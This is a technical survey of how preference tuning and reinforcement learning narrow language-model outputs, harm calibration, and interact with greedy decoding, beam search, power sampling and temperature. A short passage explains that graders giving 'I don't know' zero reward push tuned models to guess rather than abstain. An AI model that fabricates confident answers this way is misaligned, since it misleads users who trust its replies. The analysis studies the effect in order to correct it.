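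The written probabilities may not be the reason verbalized sampling produces more varied answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a direct request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many correct ones. With up to 100 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 78% of the possible answers and the direct request covered 93%.

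### Is collapse built into the objective?

Researchers call the loss of variety after tuning "mode collapse". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even perfect training would produce it, because the optimum $\pi^*$ is itself collapsed. Others have treated it as a fault in the training process that better exploration or a different penalty might fix.

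Their argument rests on the ratio between the probabilities of two replies. If two replies start out equally probable and one has a reward 0.1 higher, then at $\beta = 0.001$, which they call a common setting, the higher-reward reply becomes $e^{100}$ times as probable as the other, or about $10^{43}$. A reward model is unlikely to be accurate enough for a gap of 0.1 to justify such a large difference. When the rewards are equal, the ratio stays the same whatever the value of $\beta$, so a reply that starts out 15 times as probable as the other stays 15 times as probable.

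*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same optimum to prove that a KL penalty prevents collapse onto a single reply. Since $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero, every reply that the starting model could produce keeps some probability. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but both are correct because they use different standards for collapse. In the 80/20 example, the minority answer keeps a probability of one in a million, so someone who reads even a hundred replies will almost certainly not see it.

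Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and blame reward maximisation itself for mode collapse. In their simplified model of training, the push that an answer receives is its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, wrong answers hold the other 0.2, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both right answers exceed it by 0.2, but the first gets a push of 0.10 and the second only 0.06, which widens the gap between them although they are equally good. In this account, a KL penalty limits the process but doesn't remove its cause.

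This differs from GX-Chen and colleagues' result, where equally good answers keep their starting odds, because their result describes the endpoint of training with a penalty, while this one describes the path of training without it. Models are trained both with and without the penalty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a run of about a million training episodes on a seven-billion-parameter model with the penalty weight $\beta$ set to zero.

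When a question has one right answer, whether collapse is a fault depends on which answer the model collapses onto. Slocum and colleagues compared standard DPO with a version that has a separate setting for variety. They tested both on mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any of up to 128 attempts succeeded. Standard DPO, which concentrates more on the most probable approach, did best on easy and medium problems, where that approach was usually right. The more varied model won only on hard problems with many attempts, by 10% at 128 attempts on the hardest grade-school problems.

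### How much tuned models narrow

The formulas describe an ideal endpoint. To measure how concentrated real models are, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. For replies of $N$ tokens with total entropy $H$, it is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. $B$ would be 4 if a model always chose evenly among four tokens, and 1 if it were always certain. Computing $H$ exactly would require summing over every possible reply, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 sampled replies per prompt. For short replies, they averaged the entropy at each step. For long ones, they used the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which converges to the same value as replies get longer.

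They compared base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks from exam questions to news and story writing. The base models' branching factors were roughly two to five times as high as the tuned models'. The gap was widest at the start of a reply, where tuning could lower the factor from 12 to 1.2. Over the first five tokens, a factor of 12 gives about 250,000 effective openings, while a factor of 1.2 gives two or three. Tuning affected the branching factor much more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

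The factor also tended to fall as a reply went on, even in base models and even after a prompt of random characters. When the experimenters replaced part of a reply with random tokens, the factor jumped and then fell again. So some of the narrowing comes from a model conditioning on its own text, and tuning adds to that narrowing.

When a model has few plausible alternatives at each step, the choice of decoding rule should matter less. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics exam questions, having the models write out their reasoning before answering.

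| Model | Accuracy at T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Accuracy at T = 1, no truncation | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (tuned) | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (tuned to reason) | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (tuned) | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |

Yang and colleagues summarise this as a drop of typically under 10% for tuned models and up to 31% for base models. But in their table, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 19.8%, more than the 70-billion-parameter base model did. That is 12.5 fewer right answers per hundred questions, so decoding settings can still hurt small tuned models. Every model did better with the more concentrated setting, but none of the settings was greedy decoding.

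The narrowing may not require new knowledge or even changes to the model's weights. In one test, the large Llama 3 base model wrote most of each reply, and a much smaller tuned model supplied a single word whenever the base model had no clear next token. Most of these words came early in the reply, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. Yang and colleagues infer that base models can already produce narrow, predictable continuations, and that tuning mostly steers them toward these through typical assistant openings such as "Sure". If that is right, changing the opening of a reply can change which answer is most probable.

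### Supervised tuning can err in both directions

The KL formula can't explain all of this narrowing, because much of it happens before training on preference data. Most developers first fine-tune the base model on example replies, as with Alpaca. Yang and colleagues measured the effects of separate training stages on story writing in OLMo 2, an open model family. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this supervised stage cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the supervised stage cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. In another set of models, supervised tuning lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO or standard RLHF lowered it only slightly more, to 2.17.

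Supervised tuning doesn't always narrow a model too much, though. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt match. They divide the model's figure by the figure for the population it is meant to imitate. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the population, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

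The first experiment used small models trained on samples of different sizes from two invented languages with known probabilities. Some models' outputs were too concentrated and others were too varied. The next experiment compared four small instruction-tuned models from Google and Alibaba with people. On survey questions, three of the four started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where a similarity score replaced exact matches, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Further supervised tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

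More data reduces errors of this kind, but not those caused by the KL formula. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula turns a 60/40 preference into a 98% probability of the preferred answer, even if the developers know the raters' views perfectly. Matching the variety of human answers is also the wrong goal for a factual question. If 30% of people believe a myth, a model that matched them would repeat it 30% of the time.

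Training on one-sided examples can quickly change a model's most probable answer. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of questions about cultural values, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. With supervised tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. This training also worked when the starting model had leaned the other way, and the effect carried over to topics and answer formats absent from the training data.

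With more training, the models also increasingly failed to follow explicit instructions to answer from the opposing view, and mostly could no longer identify which answer expressed it. RLHF and DPO had the same effects. These questions have no true answer, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy. But if a model were trained into a false belief this way, asking it to consider the alternative might not get it to give the true answer.

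### What happens to calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. This bears directly on whether to pick the most probable answer. Suppose a calibrated model splits its probability 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 over three answers. On questions like this, always choosing the first answer is right 70% of the time. A random draw is right only $0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 54\%$ of the time. The general rule is

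$$\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i p_i$$

so for a calibrated model, choosing the most probable meaning is on average at least as accurate as drawing at random.

Now suppose that tuning sharpens the split to 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 without teaching the model anything. A random draw is then right 69% of the time, almost as often as the top answer, so tuning has already produced most of the gain that greedy decoding would have brought. But 98 draws out of 100 now agree on an answer that is right only 70% of the time, so users can no longer tell from disagreement between draws that the answer may be wrong.

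OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 is the best-known early evidence that this happens. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, the base model was reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but tuning harmed calibration even where accuracy improved.

Newer models have the same problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on multiple-choice exam questions. They sorted the probabilities that each model gave to the options into ten bins and computed the expected calibration error, the average gap in a bin between the probability and the share of options that were right:

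$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $|B_m|/N$ is the share of all the probabilities that fall in bin $m$. The average calibration error was about 6 percentage points for the base models and 22 for the tuned models in their normal chat format. Tuning accounted for 13 of the 16 added points and the chat format for the rest. Calibration worsened even though the share of questions on which the most probable option was right rose from 68% to 73%. The clearest example is the smallest Gemma model, whose accuracy rose from 49% to 58% while its calibration error rose from 6 points to 42.

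Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways. To handle this in open questions, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked how often that group's answer was right. Across more than 650 tests on trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics, base models of all sizes were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, but tuned models were often overconfident.

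Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference in calibration to what each kind of training rewards. Suppose that a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident. Shifting some probability away from those answers would improve its predictions of the training text, so pretraining should already have made that correction. This works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Preference tuning maximises a reward instead, which does not encourage the same correction. Nakkiran and colleagues have proved only part of this argument, but it fits a comparison of three related models, in which the base model and a version with supervised tuning were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. Slocum and colleagues also found that DPO worsened calibration on two multiple-choice tests.

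Base models are not always well calibrated, which limits the case for trusting their most probable answer. When they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems, they were underconfident. The most common final answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the sampled answers. Nakkiran and colleagues also would not expect good calibration on a collection of common misconceptions such as TruthfulQA, because its questions are not typical of the training text.

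Tuning can also make the answer depend more on how someone asks. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2's base and chat versions on paraphrases of the same questions, and the chat version's answers varied more with the wording. An answer's high probability under one phrasing may therefore be a poor guide to its probability under another.

### When the reward checks the answer

Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The optimum has the same form as before, but it depends on correctness rather than raters' preferences. At $\beta = 0.1$, tuning to this optimum multiplies the odds of every right answer against every wrong one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a right answer that started at 1% would end at 99.6% and become the most probable answer.

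Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, derive that right answers gain probability in proportion to their starting probability, and that the most probable wrong answers lose the most. This is the desired correction for someone who wants the most probable answer to be true, because highly probable wrong answers are the errors that picking the most probable output would return.

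In practice, training can reward only the answers that the model produces. If a developer samples 16 replies to a problem and the right answer has a probability of 1%, it will appear at least once only 15% of the time, so training may never reward it. Gai and colleagues prove that right answers with a higher starting probability are more likely to gain from training.

This may be part of why such training often has mixed results. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy on a single attempt often rises while the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds falls. They attribute this partly to the standard KL penalty, and Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues also blame the mode-seeking character of that divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. In their analysis, the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards matter more than the type of divergence. Single-attempt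 accuracy is the relevant measure for a user who reads only one reply.

A checkable reward can still encourage fabrication. Many graders give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Suppose one in ten of a model's guesses is right, and the model can't tell which. Guessing then scores 0.1 on average, and abstaining scores 0. At $\beta = 0.01$, tuning to the optimum multiplies the odds of guessing by $e^{10}$, so a model that began by abstaining 90% of the time would end up guessing more than 99.9% of the time. If the grader instead deducted 0.25 points for each wrong answer, guessing would score $0.1 - 0.9 \times 0.25 = -0.125$ on average, and the most probable reply would be "I don't know".

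## Greedy decoding, beam search and sequence-level sharpening

Beam search usually finds more probable text than greedy decoding does. If probable text were reliably true, widening the beam would make answers more truthful. Researchers have studied beam width most closely in translation, where very wide beams made the output much worse. In newer tests, a narrow beam often does slightly better than greedy decoding, mostly when the answer has to follow a supplied document. There is less evidence about facts the model has to recall from memory.

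### Why wider beams made translations worse

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared beam widths on eight language pairs. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Beams wider than the best width lowered quality in almost every case, mainly because they produced shorter translations.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, trace this to the way models generate text one token at a time. The probabilities of all continuations of an opening must sum to one, so if the model overrates an opening, nothing later can correct the mistake. Their example is the French phrase "un hélicoptère". Suppose a model that has processed only "un" gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. "A" can be followed by "helicopter", "chopper" or "whirlybird", so each complete translation gets 0.2 if the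 three are equally likely. Only "autogyro" fits after "an", so "an autogyro" gets the full 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with "a" and ends with a correct translation, but an exhaustive search returns "an autogyro", a different aircraft.

Stopping early has the same advantage as "an", because a finished text has no further words to lower its probability. For one sentence about British rowers winning Olympic gold, the empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, so a narrow beam would drop it immediately. A beam of 1,000 would keep it, and by the third step the correct translation scored lower than the empty one.

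Murray and Chiang measured the damage on a Russian-to-English system:

| Beam width | BLEU, no correction | Length relative to human translation | BLEU, length normalisation | BLEU, word reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 90% | 26.2 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 84% | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 81% | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 31% | 25.3 | 25.7 |

With the widest beam and no correction, 37.3% of the translations were empty. Length normalisation here is the full length correction ($\alpha = 1$). The word reward instead adds a constant $\gamma$ for each of the $n$ tokens:

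$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(w \mid x) + \gamma n$$

They tuned $\gamma$ by raising it when translations were shorter than the human ones and lowering it when translations were longer. For a beam of 10, $\gamma$ settled at 0.716, which roughly doubles a translation's weight with each extra token.

Both corrections recover nearly all the lost quality, but they don't make a wide search worthwhile. The corrected scores barely change between beam widths of 10 and 150, and they are slightly lower at 1,000. A modest beam can still help. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) reports gains of more than one BLEU point from a well-tuned beam.

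BLEU captures truth only indirectly. A translation that stops halfway may contain no false statement at all, but its recall is low.

### Answers from memory

*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison on factual accuracy, though it is now old. It tested 14 decoding rules on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a preference-tuned model, using FActScore, which measures the precision of the claims in each reply.

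| Decoding rule | How it chooses tokens | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | Keeps the most probable partial texts | 47.80% |
| Diverse beam search | Also keeps groups of partial texts different | 47.29% |
| FSD-d | Penalises repeating patterns in the text so far | 46.93% |
| η-sampling | Samples above a cutoff that depends on entropy | 46.81% |
| Typical sampling | Samples tokens of near-average surprise | 46.55% |
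| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that a weaker model rates lower | 46.11% |
| Contrastive search | Penalises tokens that resemble earlier ones | 46.09% |
| FSD | A variant of FSD-d | 46.09% |
| Temperature sampling | Samples from reshaped probabilities | 45.06% |
| Top-p | Samples from the likeliest tokens up to a total | 44.78% |
| Greedy decoding | Takes the most probable token | 44.74% |
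| Top-k | Samples from a fixed number of likely tokens | 44.11% |
| Mirostat | Samples at a target level of surprise | 44.06% |
| DoLa | Contrasts the model's last layer with an earlier one | 36.37% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that deterministic methods, which make no random draws, tend to hallucinate less. The top three methods are deterministic, but greedy decoding, the most widely used deterministic method, scored below four of the six sampling methods. The eight deterministic methods and the six sampling methods both average 45.2%. Without DoLa, which scored poorly because it often failed to end its replies properly, the deterministic average is 46.4%. The table therefore supports beam search, which beat greedy decoding by about three points, but does not support the idea that removing randomness is enough to reduce hallucination.

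Even beam search's lead is uncertain. Each method ran with the settings that worked best on each dataset, but there were nine temperatures to choose from, two beam widths and only one version of greedy decoding. A method with more settings has more chances of a high score by luck. FActScore also doesn't measure recall, and the table doesn't give the number of claims.

The choice of decoding rule mattered less after tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the standard deviation across rules was 23% of the mean score for the 7-billion-parameter base model and 6% for its chat version. For the 70-billion-parameter pair, it fell from 12% to 2%. This is consistent with the lower branching factors of tuned models. Shi and colleagues didn't run the factual test on base models, so their results don't show whether differences in factual accuracy also shrank. Greedy decoding could still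 be the worst choice after tuning. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 50.6% with greedy decoding, the lowest of all 14 rules, and 53.6% with temperature sampling, the highest.

A newer medical comparison also favours beam search, but weakly. *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation* (Presacan, Nik and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 decoding rules on translation, summarisation, question answering, dialogue and image captioning, with 100 examples of each. Beam search had the best average rank. Only five pairs of rules differed significantly, and in all five the better rule was beam search or its diverse variant. Greedy decoding was not significantly better than any sampling method.

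Across all tasks, the median advantage of deterministic decoding rules was 0.0029 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The gap was larger in question answering, where MedAlpaca 7B, a medical model, scored 0.420 with beam search, 0.384 with greedy decoding and 0.362 with temperature sampling. But word overlap is a poor test of medical truth, because "the drug raises blood pressure" shares nearly all its words with "the drug lowers blood pressure".

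### Answers from a document or an image

The evidence that more probable output is more accurate is stronger when the model is given the source text. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, cite Wan and colleagues (2023), who found that beam search produced more faithful summaries than other decoding methods, especially random sampling. Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison on one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles (XSUM) and Reddit posts (TL;DR). They measured faithfulness with AlignScore, which uses a trained model to judge whether the source supports the summary.

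| Model | Dataset | Beam search | Greedy | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | XSUM | 61.9 | 58.9 | 19.2 |
| GPT-J 6B | XSUM | 59.7 | 50.5 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | XSUM | 86.1 | 83.6 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | XSUM | 82.5 | 80.5 | 60.2 |
| BART-large | TL;DR | 84.9 | 80.6 | 42.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | TL;DR | 89.6 | 83.6 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TL;DR | 91.4 | 90.7 | 83.7 |
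| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | TL;DR | 89.1 | 87.9 | 75.6 |

In every row, beam search scores highest, followed by greedy decoding and then random sampling. Most of the improvement comes from switching from random sampling to greedy decoding. Switching from greedy decoding to beam search adds another 0.7 to 2.5 points for the two newer models. Beam search's second-ranked summary scored 0.1 to 1.4 points lower than its first.

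These are averages, and Ye and colleagues warn against assuming that the beam search summary is always better. When the two summaries are nearly alike, the greedy one may be more accurate. AlignScore measures only whether a summary is faithful to its source, not whether the summary is true.

Greedy decoding did better than sampling and beam search on questions about images. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with six sampling rules on three open models and three test sets, at temperatures of 0.7, 1 and 2. Sampling did better in only one of the 27 combinations of model, test set and temperature. On questions about charts, the smallest model got 83.1% right with greedy decoding, 81.1% with the best sampling rule and 76.1% with untruncated sampling at a temperature of 1. Beam search with 3, 5 or 10 partial texts got 81.0%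 to 81.4%. The comparison included no temperatures between 0 and 0.7, so it doesn't show whether greedy decoding is better than sampling at a low temperature.

Few of the extra errors were just differences in wording. Chen and colleagues examined 177 chart questions that were answered correctly with greedy decoding but incorrectly with top-k sampling. Only 2.5% of the failed answers meant the same as the correct one, while 43.4% were numbers that were far off.

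They also prove a condition under which greedy decoding must be at least as accurate as a given sampling rule. The accuracy of the top answers is at least the model's average confidence in them minus its calibration error on them. The accuracy of sampled answers is at most the average confidence in those answers plus the calibration error there. Greedy decoding therefore can't lose if

$$\bar{q}_{\text{top}} - \bar{q}_{\text{sampled}} \;\ge\; \text{ECE}_{\text{top}} + \text{ECE}_{\text{sampled}}$$

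For example, if a model's average confidence is 0.80 in its top answers and 0.65 in its sampled ones, with calibration errors of 0.05 and 0.06, then greedy decoding is right at least 75% of the time and sampling at most 71%. A developer can estimate the confidence levels and calibration errors from a small set of questions with known answers.

On the chart questions, the condition held for all three models against top-k sampling at every $k$ above 1. Sampling won only once, with LLaVA-v1.5, whose top answers were much less well calibrated than those of the other models. When the condition fails, the proof no longer applies, and sampling could win or lose.

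### Sharpening whole replies

A newer method keeps the random draw but favours replies that are probable as a whole. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each complete reply to a power $\alpha$ and rescale:

$$\pi_\alpha(w) = \frac{P(w \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{w'} P(w' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the length correction for beam search.) At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary sampling, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches always choosing the most probable output. Sampling at a temperature of $1/\alpha$ is similar, but it sharpens the distribution for each token separately, before the model has produced the tokens that follow.

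The model asked for Australia's capital shows the difference. Its opening "It's" leads to three replies, with probabilities of 0.22, 0.21 and 0.07. At a temperature of 0.5, the weight of "It's" is the square of the sum:

$$(0.22 + 0.21 + 0.07)^2 = 0.25$$

With $\alpha = 2$, it is the sum of the squares:

$$0.22^2 + 0.21^2 + 0.07^2 \approx 0.097$$

The opening "Sydney" leads to only one reply, so its weight is $0.27^2 \approx 0.073$ under both methods. Temperature makes "It's" 3.4 times as likely as "Sydney", while power sampling makes it only 1.3 times as likely. Power sampling gives less weight than temperature does to openings that spread their probability over many moderately likely replies.

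| Answer | Plain draw | T = 0.5 | α = 2 | T = 0.25 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 44% | 44% | 43% | 44% | 38% |
| Sydney | 34% | 23% | 35% | 8% | 43% |
| Melbourne | 22% | 33% | 22% | 48% | 19% |

Lowering the temperature pushes this model towards Melbourne, the greedy answer, and power sampling pushes it towards Sydney, the mode. Neither favours Canberra, whose probability is split between two wordings. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning, where power sampling sharpens the probability of each reasoning path separately instead of first adding up the probabilities of paths that lead to the same answer.

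Computing $\pi_\alpha$ exactly would require a sum over all possible replies. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two replies' probabilities:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens from the base model at a temperature of $1/\alpha$.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything after it.
3. Keep the new version $w'$ in place of the old version $w$ with probability
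$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{P(w')^{\alpha}\, q(w \mid w')}{P(w)^{\alpha}\, q(w' \mid w)}\right)$$
where $q(w' \mid w)$ is the chance of proposing $w'$ from $w$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block and continue until the reply ends.

If step 2 always redrew the whole reply from the model's unchanged probabilities, the ratio would simplify to $(P(w')/P(w))^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha = 4$, the method would always accept a proposal to replace "It's Melbourne" with "Sydney", because $(0.27/0.22)^3$ is more than 1. It would accept the reverse proposal 54% of the time. For typical mathematics answers of 679 tokens, the method generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding.

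### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with training the same models on mathematics problems using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. They tested both methods on MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (multiple-choice graduate-level science).

| Model | Test | Plain draw | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
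|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
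| | GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

Without any training, power sampling comes close to GRPO on mathematics for the two Qwen models and beats it on programming for all three models. The largest gap, 60 points on programming with Phi, arises partly because GRPO left that model worse than it started. Low temperature alone accounts for most of power sampling's improvement over ordinary sampling on MATH500. It provides 19 of the 25 points for the first Qwen model and 13 of the 21 for the second.

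Later work made the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) builds many partial replies in parallel and reweights them as it goes. It ran 7 to 40 times faster than the original sampler and matched or beat it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains the model to produce sharpened answers in a single generation, which raised accuracy on MATH500 by up to 23 points over the untrained model at the same temperature.

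But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) shows that the samplers don't reach their target distribution. In one Power-SMC run with 64 partial replies, the final set had only six distinct beginnings. A cruder method did nearly as well. It generates several replies at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the most probable ones. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0% on MATH500, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

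Length matters here, as it did in translation. When Talwar and colleagues generated complete replies and picked the one with the highest average log-probability per token, the same model scored 67.2%. Picking by total log-probability, which favours short replies, gave 62.6%, slightly below the score with low temperature alone.

They then trained models to match the power distribution much more closely. The base model collapsed into very short replies, but the instruction-tuned version didn't. It scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, up from 73.1% and 35.9% with ordinary decoding, and these were the best results of any method they tried on it. On Phi-3.5-mini, this training did worse than Power-SMC on mathematics. So for the base model, the approximate samplers worked partly because they failed to find the most probable text, just as a narrow beam kept translation systems from producing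 empty output.

The gains also depend on the task. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. Power sampling scored 13.8% on 30 problems from 2025, against 13.3% for greedy decoding, and 10.0% on 90 earlier problems, against 11.1% for greedy decoding. Compared with standard sampling, it raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

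Sharpening can also make majority voting less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power sampling before majority voting lowered scores in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. Suppose three routes to the right answer have a probability of 0.2 each and one route to a wrong answer has 0.4. Under ordinary sampling, the right answer has 60% of the probability and wins the vote. Power sampling at $\alpha = 4$ cuts its share to 16%, because it favors the most probable single reply, which is wrong.

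### Does power sampling help with facts?

None of these experiments tested whether power sampling helps a model recall facts, and no published study appears to have done so. The tests covered mathematics, programming, science questions and general helpfulness. GPQA depends most on knowledge, but it is multiple choice and also requires reasoning. It is also small, with 198 questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's scores under power sampling and low-temperature sampling differ by three questions.

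The gains may not carry over to short factual answers. A long calculation fails if the model draws one bad token at a crucial step, and sharpening makes such errors rarer, but a short answer has few places where they could occur. If every candidate answer is a single token, power sampling is identical to sampling at a temperature of $1/\alpha$, so its extra computation has no benefit.

And where the most probable of those answers is false, both methods make it more likely still.

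## Setting the temperature

Setting the temperature to zero is the simplest way to get a model's most probable answer, and it works when that answer is true. Temperature matters little for tuned models answering short factual questions. On long inputs, a temperature of zero makes endless loops more common, and at temperatures well above 1 some models stop producing usable answers.

### Three answers to one question

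Suppose a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A temperature of 0.5 squares these to 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then rescales them to about 66%, 24% and 11%. The next table shows how often the model would be right at four temperatures, depending on which answer is true.

| Temperature | First answer is true | Second answer is true | Third answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
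| 2 | 42% | 32% | 26% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Here, lowering the temperature helps only if the first answer is true. But a true answer in second place can also gain, if the model's other errors are scattered. Let $p_i$ be an answer's probability at $T=1$, $q_i$ its probability at temperature $T$, and $H$ the entropy of the probabilities at $T=1$. Then at $T=1$

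$$\frac{d \ln q_i}{d(1/T)} = \ln p_i + H$$

so a slight cut in temperature raises an answer's probability exactly when $p_i > e^{-H}$. The number $e^{H}$ is the effective number of answers, calculated like the branching factor. It is 2.8 in this example, so an answer gains only if it starts above 1/2.8, or about 36%.

Now suppose the true answer has a probability of 35%, one wrong answer has 40%, and 25 other wrong answers have 1% each. The effective number of answers is 6.6, which lowers the threshold to 15%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the true answer's probability from 35% to 43%, because it nearly eliminates the 25 unlikely errors. A temperature of zero lowers it to 0%, so a moderately low temperature is best for questions like this one.

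### Why a calibrated model should use zero

Users rarely know which case a question falls into, so they need a setting that works well on average. For a calibrated model, the average accuracies of always choosing the top answer and of a plain draw are

$$\text{greedy} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i p_i\right], \qquad \text{sampling} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i^2\right]$$

If a model gives each answer a probability $p_i$ equal to its chance of being correct, picking the most probable answer is right at least as often as sampling. Sampling is right with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, which is at most $\max_j p_j$ because $p_i^2 \le p_i \max_j p_j$ and the $p_i$ sum to one. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the most probable answer is right 50% of the time and a sampled answer 38%.

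Intermediate temperatures give accuracy between these two extremes. A draw at temperature $T$ is right with probability $\sum_i q_i p_i$, which is 42% at $T = 0.5$ in the example. The derivative of this sum with respect to $1/T$ is the covariance of $p_i$ and $\ln p_i$ under the probabilities $q_i$. That covariance can't be negative, because $\ln p_i$ increases with $p_i$, so lowering the temperature never reduces a calibrated model's accuracy.

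A poorly calibrated model, even a badly overconfident one, can still do best at temperature zero if its most probable answer is the one most often right. If it ranks the answers wrongly, sampling can do better. Suppose that on questions about popular myths, a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but they are right 20%, 60% and 20% of the time. The top answer is then right 20% of the time, while an answer sampled from the model's probabilities is right $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 32\%$ of the time.

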